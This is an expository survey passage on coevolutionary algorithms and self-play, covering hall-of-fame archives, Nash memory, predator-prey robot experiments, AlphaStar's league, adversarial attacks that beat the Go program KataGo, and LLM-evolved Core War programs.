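Many evolutionary algorithms copy their best individuals unchanged into the next generation so that they keep leaving descendants. In 1997 the computer scientists Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew gave a second reason to save individuals, to test later ones against them. Their hall of fame keeps the best individual of every generation until the end of the run, and new individuals compete against a random sample of them.

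Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population has gone round the cycle several times and now throws rock, as its current opponents do. Its opponents' hall of fame contains equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. A mutant that throws paper would beat every current opponent, but against the stored ones it averages 50 per cent, the same as rock. Selection therefore doesn't favour paper and no longer drives the cycle. If players also differ in skill, selection now favours skill, because a more skilled player does better against all three stored types.

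An archive limited to recent opponents stabilizes selection only over a short span of generations. Miconi and Channon note that when evolution slows, champions from neighbouring generations resemble one another, so ten of them may offer little more variety than one.

Still, a memory of ten opponents can greatly reduce cycling. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) describes using large language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight each other inside a simulated computer's memory. Lengthening the history of opponents from one to ten reduced the number of three-way cycles among the programs by 77 per cent. This reduction does not show whether the programs also became better fighters.

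### Average score, Pareto set or equilibrium

The table gives the percentage of games that four invented players win against three opponents.

| | Opponent X | Opponent Y | Opponent Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| R | 50 | 40 | 70 | 53 |
| S | 50 | 50 | 40 | 47 |

P is the best player if the aim is the highest average score, which researchers call maximum expected utility. This aim suits a player that will meet opponents at random. Under Pareto dominance, S drops out because Q does better against every opponent. P, Q and R form the Pareto set because none of them dominates another. A third aim is a Nash equilibrium, which in a contest like this one is the mixture of players whose worst result is as good as possible. Here the mixture uses Q in three quarters of the games and R in the rest, and it wins at least 55 per cent of games against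 each opponent.

Researchers have built archives for each aim. MaxSolve, which Edwin de Jong introduced in 2005, is designed to improve the average score. Simione and Nolfi describe it as an archive of limited size that receives new candidates and opponents each round, discards any it already holds, and replaces its worst candidates with better new ones. In de Jong's comparison on a test problem, MaxSolve was more efficient than his earlier Pareto archive, IPCA, over a range of settings.

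A Pareto archive treats every opponent as a separate objective. The over-specialised solvers from Watson and Pollack's number game show why this helps. Solver (9, 5) passes the problem (1, 3) but fails (19, 2), while (20, 0) does the reverse. Neither dominates the other, so the archive keeps both, together with the two problems that tell them apart. A new solver, (20, 5), passes both problems and replaces both solvers. The archive still has to keep the problems, because without (1, 3) a solver like (21, 0) would look just as good as (20, 5).

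Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack's Nash memory stores a mixture of strategies, plus others that the mixture does not currently use but may need later. Whenever the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the method adds it and calculates a new equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the memory might start with rock. When the search finds paper, the equilibrium of the two is always to throw paper. Scissors beats that, and the equilibrium of all three is to throw each a third of the time. No strategy beats this mixture, so the memory stays the same if the search finds rock again.

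This depends on keeping rock in memory while the mixture is all paper. If the memory holds only two strategies and drops rock when scissors arrives, the equilibrium between paper and scissors is to play only scissors. Rock then beats scissors, and the cycle continues.

Simione and Nolfi prefer to aim for a high average score. They object that an equilibrium need not score highly, and in the table above the mixture averages 56 per cent against P's 63. They add that Pareto methods work only for contests whose results don't vary by chance, and often require more objectives than a search can handle. But the average depends on which opponents we include. If the table had three opponents like Z instead of one, R would have the highest average and P the lowest.

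### When an archive prevents backsliding

Even if an algorithm remembers every player it has met, the best solution it reports may not keep getting better. According to *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (2005), that depends on what the algorithm is searching for.

An algorithm that reports the defender with the best average so far can report a worse one after meeting more attackers. In an invented example, six of ten possible attackers come from the left and four from the right. One defender stops every attack from the left, and another stops every attack from the right. The algorithm first meets an attacker from the left, so it reports the left defender, which would stop six of the ten. It then meets two attackers from the right and switches to the right defender, which stops two of the three attackers met so far but would stop only four of the ten. An algorithm that looked for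 an equilibrium would by now use each defender half the time, which stops half of the attacks from either side, and meeting more attackers would not change that.

Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, summarize the known guarantees. MaxSolve's results approach the highest average score without backsliding, IPCA's approach the Pareto set, and Nash memory's approach an equilibrium. Each guarantee requires the search to supply the archive with sufficiently diverse new individuals. The algorithm in the example received a lopsided sample of attackers, so such a guarantee would not have covered it.

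The guarantee for Nash memory originally applied only to symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the method to games in which the players choose from different strategies, as a predator and its prey do.

None of these guarantees covers how long the improvement will take. Yo and de Jong warn that getting close enough to the goal might take too long to be feasible, and they suggest pairing an archive with a coevolutionary algorithm that finds good new players quickly. They looked for such an algorithm on a task that Pagie and Mitchell had also used, finding the majority digit in a row of cells. They shortened the row to nine cells, which left only 512 possible starting rows, so they could check every rule against all of them.

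The researchers evolved 100 rules against 64 rows, ten times for each of four scoring methods. Coevolution found good rules with fewer contests than ordinary evolution, which tested every rule on all 512 rows. The best scoring method started with the average score and added a bonus for telling opponents apart, which was larger if few others could make the same distinction. The researchers also measured the correlation between the rules' scores and their true quality. In single runs it was sometimes negative, so in those generations the rules with higher scores tended to be worse.

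An archive also contains only opponents that the search has found. Wolpert and Macready argue in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that nobody can be sure a strategy will avoid the worst possible result without trying every reply to it, because an untried reply may beat it. Partial knowledge still saves effort. In the table of four players, once we know that Q never wins less than 50 per cent, one match between P and Z shows that P has a worse minimum, so we can skip P's other matches. Wolpert and Macready show that search methods that skip such matches do better on average over all possible games, whereas in ordinary optimization all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

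Some recent theory concerns the evolving populations instead of an archive. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) study when an algorithm keeps a strict Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which either side would do worse if it alone changed strategy. Their bounds are specific to the algorithm and the application, so programmers can use them to choose settings.

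### When old opponents dominate selection

A hall of fame grows by one champion per generation, so recent opponents make up a shrinking share of it. If each player faces ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, the average number from the last ten generations is five at generation 20, one at generation 100, and 0.1 at generation 1,000.

Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), object that selecting against past opponents weakens coevolution, because it reduces the pressure to beat the current opponent and increases the pressure to beat opponents that can no longer adapt. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and add that it ties selection to the history of one particular run.

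Several methods avoid storing every past opponent. Miconi and Channon's algorithm removes any individual after N defeats, so good players stay in the population for a long time and keep meeting new ones, and the population serves as its own archive. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) proposes measuring progress against a fixed marker that the algorithm replaces only when certain criteria are met, which makes progress from one generation to the next easier to detect while opponents drift. The best value for one of its settings depends on features of the game that users rarely know in advance, so a controller adjusts it during the run.

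Programmers can also generate new random opponents each generation. These do not tie selection to the past, but they never get stronger. Simione and Nolfi cite work on the board game Othello by Spyridon Samothrakis and colleagues, in which random opponents gave much poorer results than a variant of MaxSolve. The variant added a new player to the archive only if it beat every member, and the new player replaced the oldest one. This rule works only if a rematch between two players always has the same result.

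### Discarding changes that help only for now

Simione and Nolfi's Generalist method uses no archive of past opponents. It tries to recognize changes that improve a player against some opponents at the expense of its performance against others. It has two populations of 80, for example predators and prey, and trains one at a time while the other stays fixed. Training the predators takes five steps:

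1. The algorithm sorts the 80 prey into ten groups of eight, putting together those that do well against the same predators, and picks the best prey of each group.
2. For each of these ten prey, it selects the predator that does best against it.
3. The selected predators evolve for 100 generations against the ten prey. In each generation, every predator produces one mutated copy, which replaces it if it does at least as well.
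4. The algorithm tests the ten evolved predators against all 80 prey, including the 70 they did not train against.
5. It ranks them together with the original 80, giving more weight to results against strong prey, and keeps the best 80.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose a predator scores 0.50 against every prey. Training raises its score to 0.70 against the ten prey it trains against but lowers its score against the other 70 to 0.45. With all 80 prey weighted equally, its average falls to 0.48, so it ranks below its earlier version.

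The algorithm uses the 70 other prey as a validation set to decide which individuals survive, so they are not an independent test of the final result. They also come from the current population, so the method preserves an ability only as long as some opponent in that population tests it.

### Chasing, waiting, hiding and running

Nolfi and Floreano tested the hall of fame on simulated Khepera robots, small wheeled machines, in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator. The predator had a camera, while the prey had only infrared sensors with a range of three to four centimetres and blind spots at its rear left and rear right. A simple neural network controlled each robot, and evolution adjusted the network's connection weights. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 movement steps, and otherwise the prey scored 1.

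Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, with ten runs per experiment. The best 20 robots of a generation each left five mutated offspring. Even in the researchers' plain coevolution, every robot faced the champions of the previous ten generations.

This memory did not prevent cycling. In the best run, both species improved for a while and then suddenly got worse. Averaged over the ten runs, performance against all champions of the run did not increase at all. The researchers watched the robots and found two kinds of strategy on each side:

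| | Prey stays still near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| Predator waits for the prey to come close | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

This contest is a game of matching pennies, like the simplest contest between hosts and parasites. The prey usually changed strategy first, and the predators followed. In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and took it up again in generations 58 and 98. The predators first waited in ambush in generation 10, abandoned the tactic after 28 generations, and rediscovered it in generation 57.

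Nolfi and Floreano then replaced the ten most recent champions with ten drawn at random from all earlier generations, turning the memory into a hall of fame. Performance rose throughout the runs and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but kept them long enough to refine them. When the best robots from both methods competed, the hall-of-fame robots were harder opponents, though the difference was smaller than expected from the rising performance curves.

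The result changed when the prey also had a camera, which covered 240 degrees. Prey that could see a predator coming could get better at escaping instead of switching strategy, and both species now made progress even under plain coevolution. A hall of fame further raised performance against champions from the same run, especially for the prey. But when robots from the two methods competed, those from plain coevolution tended to win. The comparisons did not all agree, since hall-of-fame predators caught plain prey more easily than they caught hall-of-fame prey. Results also varied a lot between runs.

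Simione and Nolfi later attributed this to overfitting. A growing set of old opponents can make evolution settle early on a limited range of behaviour that works well against the archive but less well against new opponents. The camera result also suggests that the algorithm alone doesn't explain cycling, since the same algorithm made progress when the prey had a good way to improve and cycled when they didn't.

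A varied environment helped a little. When the researchers used five arenas of different shapes, some with obstacles, some runs made progress, but the average rose only for about 20 generations. They reasoned that avoiding obstacles is useful against any opponent, so losing this ability in a sudden change of strategy is a greater disadvantage.

### Is there anything general to find?

Nolfi and Floreano also tested how good their champions were in absolute terms. They froze the best coevolved prey and evolved new predators from scratch against it, then evolved new prey against the best predators in the same way. In most settings, 100 generations were enough to produce a specialist that beat the champion almost every time.

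In a harder setting, the robots carried lamps and light sensors in a larger arena with 13 obstacles. In eight of ten runs, predators that evolved against a frozen prey champion caught it less than 15 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these predators scored zero in the first generations, so selection had almost no differences in score to act on. Predators that had coevolved with their prey caught the best of them at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of ten runs. Coevolution succeeded where ordinary evolution mostly failed because its early opponents were easy to catch. Even in this setting, prey evolved from scratch could beat the best predators.

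The researchers concluded that in some contests every strategy, however sophisticated, has a simple counter. A population in such a contest can do no better than adopt whatever works against its current opponent, so cycling would be the best possible outcome and not a fault of the algorithm. They suggested that robots able to learn during their lifetime might escape the problem by choosing the right strategy for each opponent, but did not test this in these experiments.

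This is a strong claim to draw from runs of 100 generations with very simple networks. The specialists show that no perfect champion had appeared, but later champions could still have become better on average while each had some weakness. Later experiments tested for this kind of progress over much longer runs.

### 150,000 generations

In a 2019 preprint, Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated MarXbots, larger robots with infrared sensors and a camera, for 150,000 generations. Predators scored more the sooner they caught the prey, and a prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. They ran the full Generalist method five times. They also ran a simplified version, which chose opponents by average score without grouping them and ranked robots without giving extra weight to strong opponents. In a third version, all 80 robots trained against all 80 opponents, which left none for validation.

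This third version, called "vanilla", showed no evidence of historical or global progress, so having many current opponents was not enough. Both versions with validation opponents made progress. Against opponents from generation 150,000, predators evolved with the full method kept improving significantly on their distant ancestors up to generation 80,000, and prey up to generation 120,000.

This test suggests that progress slowed late in the runs. Against the final prey, predators of generation 140,000 did significantly better than those of generation 30,000 and earlier, but not significantly better than those of generation 40,000. The most recent ancestors that prey of generation 140,000 clearly surpassed were from generation 70,000. With only five runs, the test could easily have missed small gains.

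The researchers also measured the complexity of the robots' behaviour as the average change in a robot's forward and turning speed. This is low for a robot that drives steadily in a circle and high for one that often reverses. With the full method, complexity rose until about generation 90,000. Prey learned to escape both forwards and backwards and to switch between the two as needed. With the vanilla version, complexity did not change significantly.

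With the full method, complexity and performance were closely correlated across generations, at 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. This is weak evidence that complex behaviour made the robots successful, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. The complexity measure is also so simple that a robot jerking back and forth for no reason would score highly.

### Four algorithms with the same budget

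In 2025 Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca compared four methods in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, running each one ten times. Each run lasted 75 billion simulation steps, or about 240 years of simulated time at ten steps per second. The arena was three metres wide, and the prey could drive about 18 per cent faster than the predator, a difference the researchers chose so that neither species would always win. The robots' networks also had an internal memory, which the Khepera robots' networks had only in a very basic form.

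The four methods differed mainly in which opponents trained the robots:

- Archive is Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, with ten opponents drawn at random in each generation.
- Maxsolve* keeps up to 25,000 opponents and removes those that another stored robot equals or beats against opponents from all ten phases of the run. The original method assumed transitive contests, which predators and prey do not guarantee.
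- Archive* evolves ten separate populations for each species, which all add champions to a shared archive.
- Generalist chooses ten current opponents for training and tests the results against all 80. This version picks the ten that do best against the robots in training, and retests every 20 generations.

All four used the same evolutionary procedure, which uses 40 mutated copies of the parent's network to estimate how to improve it. Each update also partly follows the direction of earlier ones, which may itself help the robots stay able to beat older opponents.

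All four methods showed long-term progress in master tournaments, so none settled into an endless cycle. Only Generalist improved in every phase. The other methods sometimes got worse, though less often than they got better. The hall of fame could get worse even though it stores every past champion, because a robot faces only ten of them at a time and the method doesn't check that its successor can still beat the rest.

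Generalist also ranked first in the cross-tests, leading by 0.12 to 0.14 in the tests for predators and by 0.23 to 0.27 in those for prey. All the differences were significant. Because the cross-test formula measures the opponents' strength, the larger values for prey reflect how strong the Generalist predators were.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers chose the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of each run, and had all 40 predators play all 40 prey. Each champion therefore met one opponent from its own run and 39 from other runs.

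| Method | Average score of its predators | Average score of its prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Generalist was significantly better than the other three for both species, and Archive* was significantly better than Archive. The difference between Maxsolve* and Archive could easily have been chance. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods, and two Generalist prey did as well against the other methods' predators.

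The advantage of Archive* suggests that variety among opponents matters more than a long history. Archive* divided the same number of steps among ten populations, so each had far fewer generations to improve, but their champions presented different challenges. Maxsolve* selected its opponents for quality from a single line of descent and gained little from this selection.

The study does not show how much any of these methods adds to plain coevolution, because it did not include a plain version. Simione and Nolfi's experiment included one, but used a different evolutionary procedure. Better algorithms may not explain all of the contrast with the Khepera robots' cycles, since the bodies, networks and length of the runs had also changed. The winning method also came from the same laboratory that designed the comparison. It would be useful for other researchers to test it on a different contest,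 and Nolfi and Pagliuca say that their results may not carry over to other competitive settings.

### One odd opponent

Some of the best champions still had strange weaknesses. The eighth Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but one prey champion made it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. Another predator kept repeating the same attack against a prey from Archive* that circled it anticlockwise, and the prey avoided the attack every time.

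The researchers say that such failures were rare, and rare failures barely change an average score. Suppose a predator scores 0.60 against each of 40 prey, and one prey learns a trick that reduces the predator's score against it to zero. The average drops only to 0.585. A mutation that fixed this weakness but lowered the predator's score by 0.02 against each of the other 39 would reduce the average further, so selection on the average score would reject it. Selection on the worst score would accept it, provided that the search had found that prey.

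## Self-play in games

Like a robot with a high average score, some of the strongest game-playing programs can still lose to one unusual opponent. Most of these programs learn through self-play, in which a program trains against itself, its earlier versions or related programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program did it in the 1990s. In 2017 DeepMind reported programs that had learned Go and chess through self-play without studying human games.

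### How a program learns from its own games

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learns much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

For each position, KataGo's neural network produces a probability for every move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then looks ahead in steps called visits, with more visits going to promising moves. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the move probabilities to match how the search divided its visits. Training also adjusts the winning estimates to match the results of the games.

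Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 30 per cent and move B 60 per cent. A search of 100 visits finds that B loses a group, so it spends 80 visits on A and only 10 on B. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 80 and 10 per cent, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

The two players are copies of the same network, so neither can get so far ahead that the populations disengage. For the same reason, the win rate stays near 50 per cent however much the network improves. Developers therefore measure historical progress by testing new networks against older ones.

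### Learning from the average opponent

A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies if the game is intransitive. Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against the average of the opponents' past behaviour. George Brown proposed the underlying idea in 1951, and Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver turned it into a learning method for larger games in 2015.

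In one version of rock-paper-scissors, rock wins two points when it beats scissors, every other win is worth one point, and the loser loses as many points as the winner gains. The safest strategy is to throw paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, because no opposing strategy can beat it on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays the best reply to its opponent's last move cycles through the three moves, throwing each a third of the time. An opponent who knew only these proportions could always throw rock and win a third of a point per round. In fictitious self-play, the program plays the best reply to all the moves so far. The table shows what happens if it starts with rock and keeps its current move whenever two replies are equally good.

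| Rounds played | Rock (%) | Paper (%) | Scissors (%) | Most an opponent can win per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53 | 24 | 24 | 0.29 |
| 145 | 34 | 41 | 25 | 0.09 |
| 1,601 | 28 | 47 | 25 | 0.03 |

The program still cycles, in longer and longer runs of the same move, but the average of its past play approaches the safest mixture of moves. Its current strategy is always a single move, which is easy to beat, so the useful result of training is the average. In large games, a second neural network can learn to imitate this average.

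The last column shows the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gets against it than under perfect play by both sides, which here gives each side zero. Exploitability measures global progress because it covers every possible opponent, including those that never appeared in training.

Policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a population of players and repeats three steps:

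1. All players in the population play each other, which fills in a payoff matrix.
2. The method calculates an equilibrium mixture of the players from the matrix.
3. It trains a new player to beat that mixture and adds it to the population.

This closely resembles the Nash memory, apart from the training in the last step. In a large game, each new player takes a full training run, and the matrix for 50 players needs results for 1,225 pairings.

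Exact versions of fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But as with archives, the strategy can remain exploitable if the search misses a winning reply to it.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players, Grandmaster, at StarCraft II in 2019. Its agents first imitated recorded human games and then trained in a league of current players and frozen copies of past ones. The league had three kinds of players:

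- Main agents trained to beat everybody. They played some games against themselves and many against past members of the league.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members had in common.

When a main agent played past members, it most often met those it was most likely to lose to. Suppose it wins 90 per cent of its games against player X, 50 per cent against Y and 20 per cent against Z, and its chance of meeting each is proportional to the square of its loss rate against that player. It then plays 1 per cent of these games against X, 28 per cent against Y and 71 per cent against Z, whereas a hall of fame would give each a third of the games.

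An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player overall. A main agent that tried a narrow trick would lose to other members of the league and soon abandon the trick, while an exploiter can keep refining it as long as it beats the target. The league thus uses over-specialisation, which ruined many coevolutionary runs, to produce difficult opponents. AlphaStar's rank still measures only its average results against the people it played online.

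In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash approached an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, without a league of this kind. In 2025 researchers used self-play to train driving systems and language models, and Aaron Dharna and colleagues had language models write the competing strategies.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo seemed likely to be robust, since it had become far stronger than any human by playing against an opponent that was always trying to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the attacker only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker's search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, but did not need access to the network's weights.

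A new network loses nearly every game against KataGo, so its training could have failed through disengagement. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the attacker won more often. The attacker also learned to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board, which let it learn from games it lost.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few stray attacking stones were enough to cost KataGo territory it seemed to control. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing too soon, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

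They repeated the training against the protected program, and the new attacker exploited a different weakness. It leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the results of this "cyclic" attack against KataGo without the passing rule.

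| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More search helps KataGo, but with only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could be between about 58 and 84 per cent.

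The attacker is nevertheless a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said his team had beaten such attackers "fairly easily", according to Scientific American. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results are intransitive.

A human can also carry out the attack without computer help. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. These included games that the bot began with nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional a win against anyone.

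Other strong Go programs share the weakness. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Human players adapted the attack and beat both.

### Retraining against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the retrained network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games. The researchers then resumed the attacker's training against the new network, and the attacker began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

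*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest with later KataGo networks and tried two further defences. In the first, a defender and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds, each against the other's latest version. In the second, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's convolutional one. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

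| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic attacker | 32 | 0 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | The same attacker after more training | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91 |
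| KataGo, May 2024 | Another cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Final attacker from the same race | 65,536 | 42 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attacker trained against it | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, a different kind of exploit, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. A KataGo developer commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, suggests that the network ignores the rule because it almost never affects the result. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it more easily than the cyclic weakness.

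The results of the nine-round race resemble the master tournament of a successful arms race. Each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers when given at least 16 visits per move, and attackers did better against old defenders than new ones. Measured only against opponents from the same race, both sides made historical progress.

The researchers then trained a new attacker that had never played against the first eight defenders. It won 81 per cent of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, although its training took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. It again used a cyclic attack. Over nine rounds the defender had learned to handle the rings it met, but that ability only partly carried over to rings of other shapes.

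The defence helped. At 4,096 visits the fresh attacker won only 4 per cent of games, while the original attacker had won 97 per cent against the unprotected KataGo of 2022. But the final attacker from the nine-round race still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, so the fresh attacker's failure doesn't prove the defender was safe at this level of search.

Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a defence by how much computation it takes to find an attack that works. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and learning to resist any one fixed attack took little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find attacks with less computation. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

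### What a rating within one family can miss

The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the type of neural network is not the main cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. According to KataGo's developer, rings of stones are rare in self-play, and they vary in size, in the shape of the space inside them and in the strength of the groups around them. The network gets too few examples to learn all these cases, and what it has learned about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough.

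Self-play also does little to correct a mistake that both players make. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the copy that owns it doesn't defend it, and the opposing copy doesn't attack it. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the network's estimate.

Ratings can also fail to reveal the problem, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a vulnerable ring decides one in 10,000 games between KataGo and its older versions. If a new network won all of those games instead of half, its overall win rate would rise from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Chance alone normally shifts the win rate in a 10,000-game match by about half a percentage point, so no practical tournament among KataGo versions would detect the improvement. Against an opponent that aims for a ring in every game, the same improvement could decide nearly every result.

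KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it, receiving a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son) quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game and won the other two. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he avoided fighting in the decisive game and was not confident he would beat KataGo consistently even with two stones.

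Handicap stones place Go players on a single scale of strength. The best human needs a head start of about two stones against a top program in ordinary play, but a much weaker expert using the cyclic attack could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and win, so no single rating on that scale predicts both results.

Wang and colleagues see this as a challenge to the spinning-top picture, in which games become more transitive as players improve. Another possibility is that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests, and is still at a skill level where cycles are common.

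### Do leagues close the gap?

Both teams of Go researchers suggest that populations of players, as in policy-space response oracles or AlphaStar's league, might find such weaknesses during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this idea in another two-player contest. The researchers froze each trained agent and trained a new exploiter against it. The table shows the exploiters' results, where lower numbers mean a more robust agent.

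| Training method | Agent on the left side | Agent on the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns independently | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| League | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two agents learning at different speeds | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The exploiter learned to win more than half of its games against agents from every method, so none came close to an equilibrium. League training did better than single-player training but had no clear advantage over independent learning, although three runs per method are too few to detect a small difference. The test covered one contest and one way of running a league, so it doesn't show whether a large league would have found the cyclic attack in Go.

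Even a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe only under the rules it was trained under. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker who removes some of a player's available moves. Self-play agents, including those trained with neural fictitious self-play, did badly against this attacker in poker and other games. In one family of poker games, the attacker's advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. More training did not help the agents recover.

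### Language models writing programs for Core War

The Go experiments used a new attacker as the outside test. *Digital Red Queen*, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI published in January 2026, instead tests programs for the game Core War against a large set of human-written ones. Players have been writing these programs, called warriors, since 1984.

Two or more warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can stop an opponent by writing an illegal instruction into a cell the opponent is about to execute. It can also copy itself around the memory or split into many processes, all of which an opponent has to stop.

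The algorithm begins with one warrior, w₀. In round t, it searches for a warrior that does as well as possible in a battle with all the earlier champions:

wₜ = argmax E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁})]

E is the average over battles with random starting positions. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over time, and the warriors still alive at each moment share the points for that moment. If one warrior in a duel eliminates the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. If both survive to the end, each gets 1.

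A fixed language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and proposes changes to existing ones. The search keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and stores only the best one in each cell. A new warrior therefore has to beat only warriors that behave similarly, which preserves variety. The search gave significantly worse results when all warriors shared a single cell.

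The first experiment used fixed opponents, with a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the language model wrote without any search beat 1.7 per cent of the human-written warriors on average. After the searches, 89.1 per cent of the human-written warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average. Most of the evolved warriors were specialists that did poorly against opponents they had not trained against.

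The main experiment used 96 runs, each with a different starting warrior. After every round, the researchers tested the new champion in duels with 317 human warriors and recorded its "generality", the percentage it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds. One champion, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80.1 per cent of the human warriors and tied another 4.4 per cent.

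This improvement did not require the longer history of opponents that removed 77 per cent of the three-way cycles. Generality rose with every history length the researchers tried, including just one champion. But the short-history runs had another form of memory, because each search could start from all the earlier champions. Old abilities therefore remained available even when no current opponent tested them.

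### How similar did the programs become?

As the rounds went on, the champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which the researchers measured by a champion's score against each of the 317 human warriors. The champions' source code, compared using a numerical summary of its text, did not become more similar. The researchers liken this to convergent evolution, where unrelated species develop similar traits, such as eyes, in different ways.

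The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run and was visible only in averages over many runs. The fitted curves were logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of rounds brings the runs closer by the same amount. For example, the runs would converge as much between rounds 20 and 40 as between rounds 5 and 10.

Some of the slowing within each run comes from the method, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents, as in a growing hall of fame. That shrinking share cannot easily explain why runs with different starting warriors came to behave alike, which the researchers did not expect.

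### How much progress do the human warriors show?

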